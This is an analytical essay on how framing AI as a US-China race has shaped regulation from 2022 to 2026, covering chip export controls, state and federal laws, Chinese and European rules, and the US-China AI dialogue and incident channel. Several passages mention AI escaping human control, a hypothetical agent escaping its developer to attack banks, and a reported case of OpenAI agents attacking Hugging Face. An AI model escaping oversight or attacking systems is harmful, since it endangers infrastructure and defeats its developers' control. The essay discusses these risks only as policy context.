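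On security, Abiri expects rushed AI to worsen cyberattacks and misinformation first, then to help small groups make biological weapons, and perhaps eventually to escape human control. Rivals and criminals would obtain the same capabilities within months. But if AI spreads this fast, one country's rules can't protect it from another country's models. An American testing law, for example, would not make a downloadable Chinese model safer. The argument therefore supports rules shared by several countries better than it supports one country's rules, although a leading country reduces the danger somewhat by making the models that others copy safer.

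The article's model for careful progress is the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed to continue the research under strict containment. It flourished without a documented public health incident. But the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, so few of those scientists stood to lose customers by waiting.

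### Washington's record, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI order revoked | Looser |
| July 2025 | "Winning the Race" Action Plan | Looser at home |
| Summer 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China allowed again | Looser |
| By May 2026 | Licences to sell China the stronger H200 chip | Looser, with conditions |
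| June 2026 | Order on government access to models before release | New, but voluntary |
| June 2026 | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The chip controls of October 2022 are regulation too, since they restrict what American companies may sell and to whom. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay on American policy towards China, describes their aim as crippling China's AI development. In May 2025, Nvidia expected new restrictions on chip sales to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

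President Biden promoted both American leadership in AI and domestic safeguards. His 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In his farewell address in January 2025, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI, and warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, and a new order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This is the clearest case of a government removing a safety rule in the name of the race. Biden, who kept the rule, had also said that America had to lead. Both presidents treated AI as a race, but they disagreed about whether safeguards would make America lose it.

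The race argument also failed in Congress in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China, but it did not become law. In July, the Action Plan applied milder pressure by asking federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send money.

These decisions removed less than the word "deregulation" suggests, because Congress had never passed a general AI safety law to repeal. If race framing has made the federal government less careful, it probably did so mainly by discouraging new rules. That effect is hard to measure, because nobody can know how many bills legislators would have written if they had not been worried about China.

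### The chip reversals

The US government changed its policy on selling chips to China while continuing to talk of a race. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's export controls, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in 2025. According to Phenomenal World, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then persuaded Trump in person that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

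Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term objected that the sales would endanger America's economic and military edge in AI. Both sides wanted the United States to win, as in the companies' own lobbying over chips, so the race argument can't explain why Trump changed his mind. Huang's lobbying and the trade talks with Beijing are better explanations.

China's response also shows that a government may gain little by loosening a rule. Lutnick's remark offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

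By May 2026 Washington had licensed ten Chinese buyers for the more powerful H200, on conditions that The Next Web called unusually elaborate. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the chip, a US-headquartered laboratory had to check each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The arrangement also included a 25% share of the revenue, routed through the United States. These conditions suggest that deregulation was not the government's only aim.

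### The two decisions of June 2026

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework through which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not require a licence. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two best models. An October 2026 Lawfare article reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

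A company could therefore refuse the voluntary framework and still risk losing its product if officials disliked it. In November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was also keeping details of the framework secret. Developers had less freedom than the Action Plan had promised, and outsiders had no good way to judge whether the new controls made anyone safer.

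The US government had used export controls against China since 2022, but using them against Anthropic's models does not prove that it was acting out of fear of China. Officials might have thought a model was dangerous and used the quickest legal power they had. Whatever the reason, the decision interrupted a leading American company's sales at home, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government in a race never slows down its own developers.

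In most of its other decisions since 2025, the federal government has either asked less of American developers or limited which chips China can obtain. Race framing fits both policies, because it makes safety tests for American developers seem to hold them back and restrictions on China seem to protect the United States.

### State laws and China's binding rules

American states have kept passing AI laws despite the warnings about China. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first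 violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois went further with a law that its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which readers can't tell from the published document alone.

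These laws are good evidence that race framing does not prevent regulation, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. They mostly require companies to publish information, file reports and submit to audits, whereas SB 1047 would have required safety tests before release. Legislators may have chosen the lighter duties because of the race argument, because of other objections to SB 1047, or because they thought disclosure would work better.

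China adopted binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, when the United States had no comparable federal law. The rules require providers to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". They apply only to products offered to the public, so a company can build a model for research without meeting them.

Abiri nevertheless thinks the race influenced how China revised the rules. The draft would have required approval before any service could launch and held companies to an unrealistic standard of accuracy. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it far less onerous. Law professor Angela Zhang has argued that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

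However, the government kept its controls on content, which serve the Communist Party's hold on power more than they prevent catastrophes. China could therefore have strict AI rules and still do little about the dangers described in models of the AI race. Abiri also concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because China has no open hearings or public record of how officials reached their decisions. Officials might have relaxed the draft to compete with America, to help the economy, or because companies could not have complied with it.

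### Europe and Britain

The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but has adopted some of the same language. Its AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, aims to make the EU a global leader in AI and stresses competitiveness. Two months earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off.

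In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay fits the argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and the EU might have postponed the duties for that reason alone.

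Britain has put more emphasis on keeping AI under control. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, although Abiri points out that the only firm commitment in its declaration was to meet again. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Burnham may think that a national law would achieve little by itself, but British developers will have no dedicated law while the government waits for other countries, much as they would if Britain were trying to win a race.

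### The United States and China start talking about AI

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It was the first agreement of its kind between the two countries, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that it came after months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. The two countries cooperated little on AI after that until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Next Web found that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

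Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and both leaders agreed to use it, so the dialogue covers ordinary AI as well as systems far more capable than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

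Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet did not define "incident". The term could cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to a swarm of agents attacking power stations. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

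Neither government agreed to limit how capable its models could become or how fast its companies could develop them. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

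His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a different reason for keeping the agreement modest. He wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20, which includes many American allies, not to govern AI. Its dislike of international rules is therefore not only about its rivalry with China, and it might have refused binding limits even if China had been far behind.

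### What followed in Shenzhen

On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He presented this as compatible with competing for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

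Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left their disagreements over AI chips unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

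Bessent reported the main result on AI the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that the pledge covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own target during a battle that a general had started.

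China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that pledge. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not refer to weapons. At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

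The pledge extends the Lima agreement beyond nuclear weapons, but it has no published text against which to check compliance. Even with one, checking would be hard, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not.

### Did race framing block cooperation or prompt it?

Trump's remark about guardrails is the most direct evidence that race framing held back cooperation, because he gave American leadership as his reason for not going further. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

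China has resisted limits too. Its position paper on global AI governance supports responsible development in principle but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. At the British summit in 2023, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. A country that is behind has reason to fear that limits would keep it behind, even if its leaders dislike talk of a race.

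Rivalry also gave the two governments a reason to talk. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Allies would be less likely to make that mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, during the nuclear arms race, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests two months later.

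Competition and fear of accidents may not have been the main causes of the talks. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, before OpenAI halted training over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the attack might have influenced the incident channel but probably not the decision to talk. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the May summit as part of six months of broader efforts to reduce tensions, during which Washington eased some chip controls and Beijing suspended its controls on rare earths. The leaders may have added AI to the agenda because they were already meeting and wanted something to announce.

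The two governments' agreements so far would hardly slow either country's AI companies. The governments can exchange views, share test methods and warn each other of accidents while their companies develop models as fast as before. Race framing seems to have allowed cooperation that doesn't slow development and discouraged limits that would. But new diplomatic efforts often begin with easy steps, so two governments that did not think they were racing might have made the same modest start.

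Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be a useful next step, because the channel depends on governments admitting accidents to their main rival. A warning about an escaped agent also reveals something about what the agent can do. Officials who believe that whoever wins with AI wins would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Their silence would be harder to justify if they had already agreed which accidents to report.
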